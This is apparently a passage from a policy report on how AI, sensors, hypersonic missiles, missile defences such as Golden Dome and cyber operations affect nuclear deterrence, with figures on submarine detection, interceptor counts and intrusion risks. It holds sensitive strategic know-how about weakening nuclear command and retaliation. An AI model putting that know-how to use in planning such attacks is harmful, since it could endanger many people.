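In the model, the chance of finding a submarine is 63 per cent after one full sweep and 95 per cent after three, but it never reaches 100 per cent. The model assumes that the searchers detect any submarine within range and that the submarine does not know they are coming. After finding one submarine, they would have to find every other one without losing track of the first.

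Physics also limits other sensors. Radar satellites might detect the surface waves from a submarine moving fast at shallow depth, if operators already knew where to look. Fetter and Sankaran write that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves. Magnetometers measure how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. This effect weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects the submarine from only 10 times as far. The best current sensors might extend detection range from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres, if engineers could filter out the much larger natural changes in the field.

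The ocean is vast compared with such ranges. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning that area once a day, using reliable sensors with a range of 5 kilometres, would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones in continuous operation.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and the improvement would be gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

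Others are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. The ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that avoiding detection might become impossible, and David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, argues that submarines will no longer move unseen. According to an Asia Times article, he expects the oceans to become transparent in the mid-2030s. The same article reports Chinese claims that a network of sensors could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two British analysts replied that this would require many connected layers of sensors and, presumably, extensive data on the sounds of particular submarines.

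In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a sensor network that China is building in the western Pacific, with five layers from the seabed to space. It could make nearby seas dangerous for American attack submarines, and so make China's own missile submarines safer. Finding American missile submarines in mid-ocean is a very different task. Stefanick expects new undersea technology to help defenders most, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home.

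Russia and China depend more than the United States on keeping their submarines in protected waters close to shore, because their submarines are easier to detect. The Belfer Center brief reports that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Since then, Russian submarines have become quieter, and the American attack submarine fleet has shrunk from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* summarises modelling by NATO scientists that found warmer seas could also sharply reduce sonar ranges in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

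### Is survivability eroding?

Lieber and Press concluded in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making both hardened and hidden nuclear forces more vulnerable. They recommended that the United States improve its ability to attack nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives an enemy fewer targets to destroy. Their case is strongest for silos. Snyder and Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting that the American submarine fleet would survive.

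Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argued in 2023 that AI could help a country hide its nuclear forces more than it helps an enemy find them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises this idea as a "fog of war machine". Software could choose when to move launchers, where to place decoys and which false signals to send, so that the enemy's picture of the force looked complete but was wrong. This would work best against an attacker that trusted its own software. The defender might not know whether the deception had succeeded.

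Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, stress the physical obstacles to a "splendid first strike", which would destroy an enemy's entire arsenal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that expanded on their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, they said AI could make submarines and launchers easier to track, but an attacker would still have to find them all at once. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, or would risk an attack on that basis.

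How much AI matters also depends on what counts as a successful first strike. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. Advocates of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Missile defences might also stop some of the surviving weapons. By the standard of damage limitation, AI could matter well before it made possible a "splendid" first strike, one that left the enemy unable to retaliate.

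The most serious challenge to the sceptics concerns the speed of change. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation on which deterrence rests. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, raise a similar concern in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They point out that the first new American missile submarine will take 11 years to build and that even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. AI might find a way to defeat these weapons faster than the government could modify them.

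AI research can speed up inventing a better sonar algorithm much more than building 100,000 underwater drones. A rival would also probably notice the drones. Software alone is more likely to bring a sudden gain in finding mobile launchers than in finding submarines, because satellites already collect much of the data on launchers. Even then, a defender could deploy netting or decoys much faster than it could build a submarine, if it knew it needed them.

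The risk is greater for a state with a small arsenal and little territory. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there are ten, but only 0.6 per cent if there are 100. Lieber and Press themselves expected the strongest states to keep their forces secure while weaker ones struggled. Present evidence supports that forecast better than the forecast that nuclear forces in general will cease to be survivable.

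### AI targeting in recent wars

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The American forces that fought Iran in 2026 had far better tools, including the Maven targeting system. Their rapid strikes on thousands of targets are good evidence that AI can speed up a large bombing campaign. However, the number of targets hit does not measure the share of Iran's hidden launchers that the Americans missed.

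A conventional campaign can also succeed with methods that would fail in a nuclear first strike. If an air force destroys 30 per cent of the remaining launchers each day, only 3 out of 100 are left after ten days. But 70 are left after the first day, and a nuclear-armed defender could use them. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its air defences were much weaker than those of Russia or China.

Two other recent attacks did affect nuclear forces or the facilities that support them. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to damage bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. They were parked in the open at known airfields, so the attack is better evidence of poor protection than of an ability to find hidden weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled weapons could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation,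 and states that India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but that is little evidence of how a government would react if it thought it was losing its entire arsenal.

### What the fear of exposure can do

A government may act on this fear long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Better sonar or satellite networks are at least partly visible, but a rival can upgrade the software that analyses existing data without anyone noticing. The defender then must guess how exposed its weapons are, and military planners usually assume the worst.

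A state that believes AI has made its launchers more vulnerable may build more of them. Suppose it has 100 launchers and wants 20 to survive an attack. If it expects to lose half, 50 would survive, which is more than enough. If it comes to believe from reports about AI that it would lose 95 per cent, it needs 400. If the true figure is still 50 per cent, 200 of those 400 would survive, ten times as many as it wanted. Its rival might expand its own force in response.

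In a crisis, the state may also send its launchers out of their bases early. This makes them harder to destroy but can look like preparation for an attack. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an enemy able to detect the first signs of dispersal might feel pressure to strike before the launchers leave. The defender could avoid this danger by keeping more launchers on the road at all times, but that would cause more wear and accidents and give the enemy more chances to study how the launchers move.

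Other precautions weaken control over the weapons. Winter-Levy notes that crews may drive faster, use their radios less or receive authority to launch without an order from national leaders, all of which make accidents more likely. A government that expects to lose most of its missiles also has a stronger reason to launch on warning. Its opponent, knowing this, may grow more afraid to wait, even if neither side can find most of the other's weapons.

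Restraint is difficult because the sensors used to find nuclear forces are also used in conventional war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes how the search for mobile missiles is extending to nuclear forces. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States will improve these sensors anyway, so holding back on nuclear targeting would achieve little. But a government can still decide where to use them. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines in a conventional war. The American navy would give up some military advantage, but China would have less reason to fear that it was about to lose its deterrent.

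## New missiles and missile defences

A warhead that survives a first strike still has to get past the attacker's defences. Russia and China have developed gliders and other new missiles partly so that their warheads would get through. These missiles may also give the other side less warning, or leave it unsure what is coming and where it will land.

### How the new missiles fly

An ordinary intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for three to five minutes and then coasts through space. Nothing slows or turns it there, so radar operators can calculate early where its warhead will land. It usually rises more than 1,000 km above the Earth, but it can also reach its target sooner by flying a flatter, shorter path called a depressed trajectory.

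"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and long-range ballistic missiles have been that fast since the 1950s. Unlike these missiles, the weapons now called hypersonic can manoeuvre inside the atmosphere at such speeds for much of their flight.

A boost-glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile, but it drops back into the upper atmosphere early, pulls up, and glides without an engine before diving at its target. Russia's Avangard and China's DF-17 are examples. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. In their model, the glide begins 10 minutes after launch and 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km a second. Air resistance then cuts the glider's speed by about half over the next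 6,000 km.

A hypersonic cruise missile has an air-breathing engine to maintain its speed, but it is slower and has a shorter range than a long-range glider. Russia's Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, flies slower than sound but could stay in the air for many hours and approach from any direction. In October 2025 the chief of Russia's General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, reported a test flight of 14,000 km that lasted about 15 hours.

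| Missile | Speed | Path | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, usual arc | About 7 km/s when the engines stop | High and predictable | 30 minutes for 8,100 km |
| Ballistic, depressed trajectory | Similar | Lower but still predictable | A few minutes less than the glider |
| Boost-glide vehicle | 6 km/s, falling to about 4 | Mostly below 50 km, can turn | 26 minutes for 8,100 km |
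| Hypersonic cruise missile | About 1.8 km/s | 20–30 km up, can turn | 9 minutes for 1,000 km |
| Burevestnik | About 0.26 km/s | Close to the ground, can turn | 15 hours for 14,000 km |

At short range, the launch site matters more than the type of missile, because even an ordinary ballistic missile covers 1,000 km in eight or nine minutes.

### Do hypersonic missiles shorten warning?

Advocates of hypersonic missiles have described them as far faster than existing weapons and nearly invisible to warning systems. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), which tests a neural network that forecasts the missiles' paths, calls them "a revolutionary advancement in modern warfare". Tracy and Wright concluded that the missiles were at best an evolutionary advance.

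The argument about speed is convincing. A glider arrives a few minutes sooner than a ballistic missile on its usual arc, but a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrives sooner than both. Russia and the United States have been able to attack each other that quickly for decades.

Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light a glider gives off. Infrared satellites would detect its launch because it needs a rocket as large as an intercontinental missile's. Friction with the air then heats its surface to well over 1,000°C. The older American warning satellites could detect a glider for the first 19 minutes of a glide that began at 6 km a second. The newer ones could probably follow it until it slowed to 1.6 km a second. By then it could veer no more than 200 km, so the area at risk would be about the size of Pennsylvania.

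Radar detects a glider later than a ballistic warhead because the glider flies lower and the curve of the Earth hides it for longer. A radar at sea level can detect a glider 40 km up from about 700 km away, and a glider at 4 km a second covers that distance in three minutes. The same radar could pick up a ballistic warhead on its usual arc more than ten minutes before impact. Radars along the route might detect the glider sooner, but it may be able to fly around them.

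Tracy and Wright inferred that gliders are unlikely to reduce the time to respond by much, which is true of the first alarm but not of its confirmation. In Blair's timetable, American radars confirm an attack 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and the president has to give an order by about minute 20. If radar first detected a glider at minute 23, the president would have to decide on infrared data alone or wait for the explosion. Gliders therefore weaken the main protection against false alarms, which was the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. A state without warning satellites, such as Pakistan, would lose most of its warning time.

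Two replies to the study soon appeared. Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) objected that Tracy and Wright had modelled only long-range gliders, which account for a fraction of American hypersonic programmes. The objection is fair, and Wright and Tracy later studied another type of weapon in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (2025). Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether a glider that last flew in 2011 was a good guide to newer designs, and noted that Tracy and Wright had accepted that better performance would change their results.

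In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) estimated from test flights that the HTV-2 generated about 2.6 times as much lift as drag. By a rough calculation, a newer glider with a ratio of 4 would cover 5,000 km in about 15 minutes instead of 16. Even a glider with no drag would need nearly 14 minutes, so no improvement in design could make delivery much faster. A better glider would, however, have more speed left at the end, which would help it get past defences. Wright and Tracy later found that gliders must stay fast throughout the glide to evade existing defences.

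### What the missile carries and where it is going

A country can track an incoming missile perfectly and still not know what warhead it carries or where it will land. Warhead ambiguity arises when a missile is dual-capable, because satellites and radar cannot show whether the warhead on board is nuclear. China's DF-26, for example, can carry either kind. Target ambiguity arises when a missile can manoeuvre in flight. A glider initially heading for the middle of a continent can end up thousands of kilometres to either side, so the defender may not know until the last few minutes whether it will strike an airfield, a missile field or the capital.

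The two ambiguities can make each other worse. Suppose officers think there is a 10 per cent chance that an incoming glider is nuclear and a 25 per cent chance that it is heading for the capital. If the two are independent, the chance of a nuclear strike on the capital is 2.5 per cent. But an enemy is more likely to use a nuclear warhead on a capital than on an airfield. If it would use one only on the capital, the chance is 10 per cent. Officers would have to guess which figure is closer, and a leader who assumes the worst about both the warhead and the target will act as if the chance were 100 per cent.

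Russia's Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can reach most of Europe, is an example of warhead ambiguity in practice. *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (Terajima, 2026) describes it as probably a modified Rubezh, a missile that Russia designed for nuclear warheads. Russia first used the Oreshnik in November 2024, against the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. By September 2026 it had fired the missile at Ukraine three times, with six warheads each time (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*), all of them conventional.

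Each conventional launch makes the next one less alarming, which lowers the risk that someone mistakes it for a nuclear attack. But Russia can also more easily pass off a nuclear launch as another conventional one, at least until the warheads explode. Before the first strike, Russia told the United States through a channel for avoiding nuclear accidents that a missile was coming. This notice removed much of the danger, but a government planning a nuclear attack could send the same message.

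*Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports a leaked letter from a Russian factory which suggests that a guidance fault may cause the Oreshnik to miss by tens of kilometres. A conventional warhead that lands that far from its target does no military damage, and even a nuclear one would fail to destroy a bunker or an airfield. If the letter is genuine, the missile has so far been more useful for frightening people than for destroying targets. Observers could also conclude that such an inaccurate missile makes sense only with nuclear warheads, and therefore treat every launch more seriously.

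The absence of a nuclear crisis after three launches is only mildly reassuring, because all three missiles landed in Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in September 2026 that Oreshnik units had deployed to Belarus, only minutes' flight from several NATO capitals. A launch from there towards Kyiv could be hard to tell from one towards Warsaw while the engines are still burning. A ballistic missile's impact point becomes clear soon after the engines stop, so the Oreshnik's target would stay uncertain for minutes at most, whereas a glider's could stay uncertain for nearly the whole flight.

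Neither ambiguity would matter much to Britain or France, which could let a single missile land and still retaliate from submarines. The danger is greater when a missile may be heading for a country's leaders, or for forces that must launch on warning to survive.

### Why defences can look offensive

An opponent may see missile defences as part of a first strike, although the government that builds them usually says that they can only save lives. If a first strike leaves the opponent with 20 warheads, a defence that stops 80 per cent lets 4 through. Against an undamaged force of 1,000, it would let at least 200 through. The defence therefore helps a state that attacks first much more than one that waits to be attacked, which it barely protects. In the threshold model, it lowers Lf, the loss from striking first.

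This argument depends on several assumptions. The first strike has to destroy 980 of 1,000 warheads, which is very hard if many are on submarines. The attacker also has to consider four nuclear explosions bearable, although the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. And the defence has to keep stopping 80 per cent of the warheads however many objects it faces.

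It would be unlikely to do so, because an attacker can saturate it, which means sending more objects than it can handle. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so some of the objects can be cheap decoys. Suppose a defence can engage only 100 objects, with an 80 per cent chance of destroying each, and cannot tell a good decoy from a warhead:

| Attack | Objects | Warheads stopped | Warheads that get through |
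|---|---|---|---|
| 20 surviving warheads | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 surviving warheads with nine decoys each | 200 | 8 | 12 |
| 1,000 warheads, no decoys | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |

With decoys, three times as many of the weakened retaliator's warheads get through. But the retaliator cannot be sure before a war that its decoys will work, and the defender may learn to distinguish them from real warheads. A cautious retaliator will assume that the defence works well and build more missiles, while the defender's planners assume that it works badly and ask for more interceptors.

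### What the physicists found

The American Physical Society studied whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession, over the next 15 years. It concluded that the current American system's capabilities are low and will probably remain low. The study did not cover the larger and more advanced forces of Russia and China.

That system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that steers into the path of a warhead in space and destroys it by collision. In 20 tests since 1999, interceptors hit their targets 11 times. The tests were easier than intercepting missiles in a war would be. In every success the target was in bright sunlight against a dark background, only two tests used targets that flew as far as an intercontinental missile, and any decoys were much brighter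 or dimmer than the warhead.

Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor succeeded 55 per cent of the time, as in the tests, and failures were independent, four would have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Ten warheads without decoys would use up 40 of the 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about 66 per cent. Firing more interceptors does not help if they all head for the same decoy or share a design flaw. The 44 interceptors would cover only 11 objects, and a single missile could release that many.

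The report is less useful for judging simple attacks. It quotes the Pentagon's testing office, which says the system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which builds the system, rejected the conclusions of the 2022 edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

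Defences against shorter-range missiles have done better, and advocates often point to them. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, about 60 ballistic missiles continued towards their targets, and Israeli and American defences seem to have stopped 60 to 80 per cent of them. That was a success against conventional warheads, but a single nuclear warhead among the missiles that got through would have been a catastrophe. Long-range warheads are also harder to intercept because they arrive more than twice as fast.

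An interceptor could avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released anything. It would have to be close by at that moment, which is why designers want to put interceptors in orbit. But a satellite in low orbit cannot hover over North Korea, so most of the interceptors would always be somewhere else. The American Physical Society estimated how many it would take to stop ten missiles launched almost together:

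| North Korean missile | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuelled, burns for nearly 5 minutes | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Solid-fuelled, burns for nearly 3 minutes | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Giving people half a minute to decide whether to fire would more than double the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuelled missiles, which is a strong financial reason to let software fire them. A mistake would be less serious than one with a nuclear weapon, but still serious, because many of the interceptors would be flying over China and their debris could fall there or in Russia.

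The attacker can also counter these defences cheaply. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) cites Pentagon studies which found that a long-range missile could burn out in less than a minute. A space-based interceptor could hardly reach such a missile in time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models a range of threats and concludes that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures. The American Physical Society estimated that each missile added to a salvo costs the attacker about $20 million, and that countering it costs the defender about 1,000 times as much. The estimate uses satellite and launch costs from 2012. Cheaper rockets could cut the defender's costs by a factor of ten or more, but the attacker would still have the cost advantage.

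### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. That May he promised that the system would cost $175 billion and be operational before his term ended, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*.

The plan now has a longer timetable and a more modest first stage. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave the first public details in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to protect against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, depends on newer technology such as lasers. No space-based interceptor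 is in service, but twelve companies have passed ground tests for them, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ more than sixfold. Guetlein put it at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system able to do what Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The longer period explains little of the gap, because buying the equipment alone would cost more than $1 trillion. Most of that would go on 7,800 space-based interceptors, which could engage only ten targets at once, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* notes.

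Guetlein told Congress that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems (quoted in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). CBO described its design as one illustration, not the administration's plan, and the Pentagon refused to brief it on the real one. The two sides most likely priced different systems. If so, the cheaper one will not do everything the order calls for. Even the $1.2 trillion version could not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Chomsky's summary of CBO's report, *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost*.

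Money is now the immediate obstacle. Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in 2025 through a special budget bill that needed only Republican votes, and Trump asked for about $17 billion more for Golden Dome in 2027, mostly through the same kind of bill. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a Republican-led Senate committee cut that request sharply in its draft spending bill and said that relying on special bills "threatens" the programme. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with money already committed, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026). But in August Guetlein had warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding it a priority.

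### Russian and Chinese responses

Rivals respond to missile defences before they know whether the defences work. Russia presents the Avangard glider, the Burevestnik cruise missile, the Poseidon torpedo and the heavy Sarmat missile as answers to American defences. The Sarmat can carry many warheads and devices to confuse interceptors. China has developed decoys, gliders and manoeuvring warheads. It reportedly put a glider into orbit during a test in 2021, and it appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. The American Physical Society points out that American interceptors on land and at sea could soon outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike.

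Missile defences are probably not the only reason countries build new missiles. More accurate American warheads would give China a reason to build silos even if the United States had no interceptors, and weapons programmes also serve prestige and military budgets. But a nuclear-powered cruise missile such as Russia's Burevestnik is hard to explain without missile defences. An ordinary ballistic missile is easier to build and reaches its target far sooner, so the Burevestnik's main advantage is that it can fly around and underneath defences designed for ballistic missiles.

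### The case for limited defences

Supporters of missile defence argue that it can strengthen deterrence even if some missiles get through. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* presents Golden Dome as a way to protect Americans from attack. It traces the idea of using several layers of interceptors, each giving another chance to hit, back to President Reagan's 1983 programme.

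The argument is most persuasive for small attacks. Suppose an enemy wants to kill a president with one warhead, or to frighten the United States out of a war by destroying one base. One reliable missile is enough if there is no defence, but if a defence stops 80 per cent of warheads, the enemy needs 11 to be 90 per cent sure that at least one gets through. An attack with 11 missiles looks like the start of a nuclear war and is likely to provoke a much larger response, so the enemy may decide against it. A defence could also stop a missile launched by accident.

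Protecting leaders could also make a crisis less dangerous. A president who expects to survive the first few minutes has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, delegate authority or automate retaliation. The first stage of Golden Dome fits this reasoning fairly well. If it let the president wait until radar confirmed a glider, or until the glider's warhead exploded, it would make up for some of the warning time that gliders take away.

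However, a rival has to believe that a limited defence will stay limited. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the law that defines the purpose of American missile defence. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy refers to defeating "large missile barrages", according to SpaceWar. Interceptors in orbits that never pass far north of North Korea could not reach missiles from Russia's present launch sites, but they would threaten Chinese missiles. The United States could also add orbits that covered Russia. New missiles take a decade or more to develop, so Chinese planners in 2026 have to prepare for the defences the United States might have in 2035 and after, whatever the Pentagon deploys in 2028.

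## Attacks on nuclear command networks and satellites

An attacker can also weaken a deterrent by interfering with the computers, radio links and satellites that connect leaders to their weapons, without destroying or intercepting any missiles. This could easily happen in a conventional war, because armies use cyberattacks and jamming against ordinary military networks, and nuclear forces share some of that equipment.

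### What a cyber operation could do

Cyber espionage copies data from a network, while a cyberattack alters the data or stops the network from working. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes how either could convince a nuclear-armed state that its deterrent is in danger.

An intruder could falsify warning data by showing missiles that don't exist or hiding real ones. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, showed the plant's operators normal readings while the machines failed. A state planning a surprise attack would want to hide its missiles in a similar way. It would have little use for a false alarm, which might make its victim launch. A false alarm would be more useful to a third party that wanted two of its enemies to fight. Either deception would have to get past the kind of cross-checking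 between sensors that exposed the false alarm of 1979.

An intruder could also block a launch order. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, because a state with enough time could find other ways to send the order, including non-electronic ones. He thinks a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button". How much a pause matters depends on the weapon. In Blair's timetable, a 20-minute delay would hold up the American order until after the first Russian warheads had exploded, so missiles in silos might never take off, though a submarine could still fire the next day.

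Command networks may also hold the positions of mobile launchers. An intruder with lasting access might follow a launcher continuously, whereas a satellite in low orbit can observe a given place only when it passes over. Continuous tracking would lower Lf, the loss the intruder's government expects if it strikes first. The defender can protect itself by not recording the positions, recording them only roughly, or planting false ones.

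Merely suspecting a cyberattack can do harm, because a skilful one may leave no sign. Acton points out that a state might discover an attack only when it tried and failed to launch its weapons. A government that believes its opponent is highly skilled could therefore suspect an attack without any evidence, and its technicians may blame hackers for a fault caused by worn-out parts. Suspicion of hidden malware can persist because no event clearly disproves it, whereas a false missile warning ends when no missiles arrive.

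Some precautions against hackers create other dangers. A state could remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, for fear that a hacker might use the locks to block authorised use. It could also delegate authority to the officers who can launch without electronic communications, but these officers are relatively junior and numerous, which makes a mistaken launch more likely.

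### Why spying looks like preparation for attack

Before a state can attack a protected network, it usually has to break in, learn how the network works and leave itself a way back. Spying involves much the same steps, and Buchanan and Cunningham write in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that a network's operators often cannot tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Studying the malware may reveal its purpose, but that can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if the malware can only copy files, the intruder could use the same flaw to launch an attack until the operators find and close it.

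Nuclear powers have strong reasons to watch each other's forces all the time, so finding an intruder in a command network should often change the victim's estimate of the chance of an imminent attack very little. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent, and an opponent about to attack would be inside the network 95 per cent of the time. If an opponent with no plan to attack would be there 60 per cent of the time, the discovery raises the estimate only to 1.6 per cent. But the victim knows only about the intrusions it has caught, so it may underestimate how often opponents break in just to watch. If it puts that figure at 5 per cent instead of 60, the same discovery raises its estimate to 16 per cent, even though the intruder may have broken in only to make sure that the victim was not preparing a strike.

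The victim of a cyberattack can also misjudge what the attacker meant to hit, or who the attacker was. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used, and about 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection. Acton warns that malware aimed at a conventional network could spread into a nuclear one. Attackers may not know every link between the two, and they can rarely test the malware on the real target, because the victim could discover it and fix the flaw it exploits. In a crisis, a state might also blame its opponent for a third party's intrusion.

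Cyber operations in general seem less dangerous than these scenarios. Lonergan's *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* argues that their secrecy gives leaders room to hold back, and that states hesitate to lose a good source of intelligence by using it for an attack. It treats threats to NC3 as a narrow exception. States should be especially reluctant to lose access to an enemy's nuclear command, since few sources of intelligence are worth more. That reluctance would weaken once a war began and each side expected the other to shut it out soon anyway.

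### What auditors have found

The American command system consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The age of some equipment has given it some protection. Until 2019, one network for sending launch orders used computers that ran on eight-inch floppy disks and could not be hacked over the internet. The digital networks that replace such equipment are faster but give intruders more ways in.

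No public audit measures how vulnerable NC3 is, and the closest evidence comes from tests of other weapon systems. According to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018), testers with relatively simple tools took control of American weapon systems under development and worked largely undetected. Some weaknesses were as basic as poor passwords and unencrypted messages, yet the officials in charge had believed their systems were secure. Nuclear networks are probably much better protected, but those officials' misplaced confidence is a reason not to rely on official assurances.

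In 2022 GAO audited the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads, and found that the agency had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. GAO later reported that the agency had not fully carried out any of its recommendations by May 2023. The warheads may be safer for now. According to ExecutiveGov, officials told the auditors that current warheads contain little vulnerable computer technology because they are so old, but newer designs due by the end of the decade may contain more.

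The most relevant audit began only in January 2026. It will assess how well the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks to its high-risk NC3 systems, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).

Russian specialists disagree about whether their country's nuclear command system is safe from cyberattack. Acton quotes three experts, including a former general in the missile forces, who consider it isolated, highly protected and therefore probably safe. He also quotes a Russian scholar who calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat, because they might paralyse the whole command system. News reports that Russia has created cyber-defence units for its nuclear forces suggest that its military is not entirely confident in the system's security.

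### AI and the search for software flaws

AI models can now help researchers find serious flaws in software that millions of people rely on. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no known mass exploitation.

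A software flaw is dangerous from the time attackers can use it until operators fix it. If attackers need 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack and operators install the fix in 20, the system is never exposed to that attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the system is exposed for 18 days. Operators of a nuclear network might need months to install a fix, because they would first have to make sure that it did not block warnings or orders.

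But nuclear networks have an advantage over PHP, whose code anyone can download and search for flaws with a model. An outsider would first have to steal the code of a nuclear command system, while the system's owner can audit all of it, preferably before putting it into service. AI may therefore favour defenders more here than on the open internet. The advantage is smaller where a system contains commercial or open-source parts that outsiders can study. *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), an annual survey by the Secure World Foundation, an American space-policy organisation, discusses the possibility of attacking satellites through open-source software.

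AI can also monitor a network for signs of intrusion. Scharre and Depp found that this was one of the few nuclear uses of AI on which work was continuing. But if better detection suddenly reveals spies who have been in a state's network for years, the state may mistake their presence for the start of an attack.

### Fabricated evidence in a crisis

Forgers can influence the people who use NC3 without breaking into it. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to an invented news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear destruction, writing that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story was plain text on an obscure website. Israel's defence ministry said it was false, and the incident had no further consequences.

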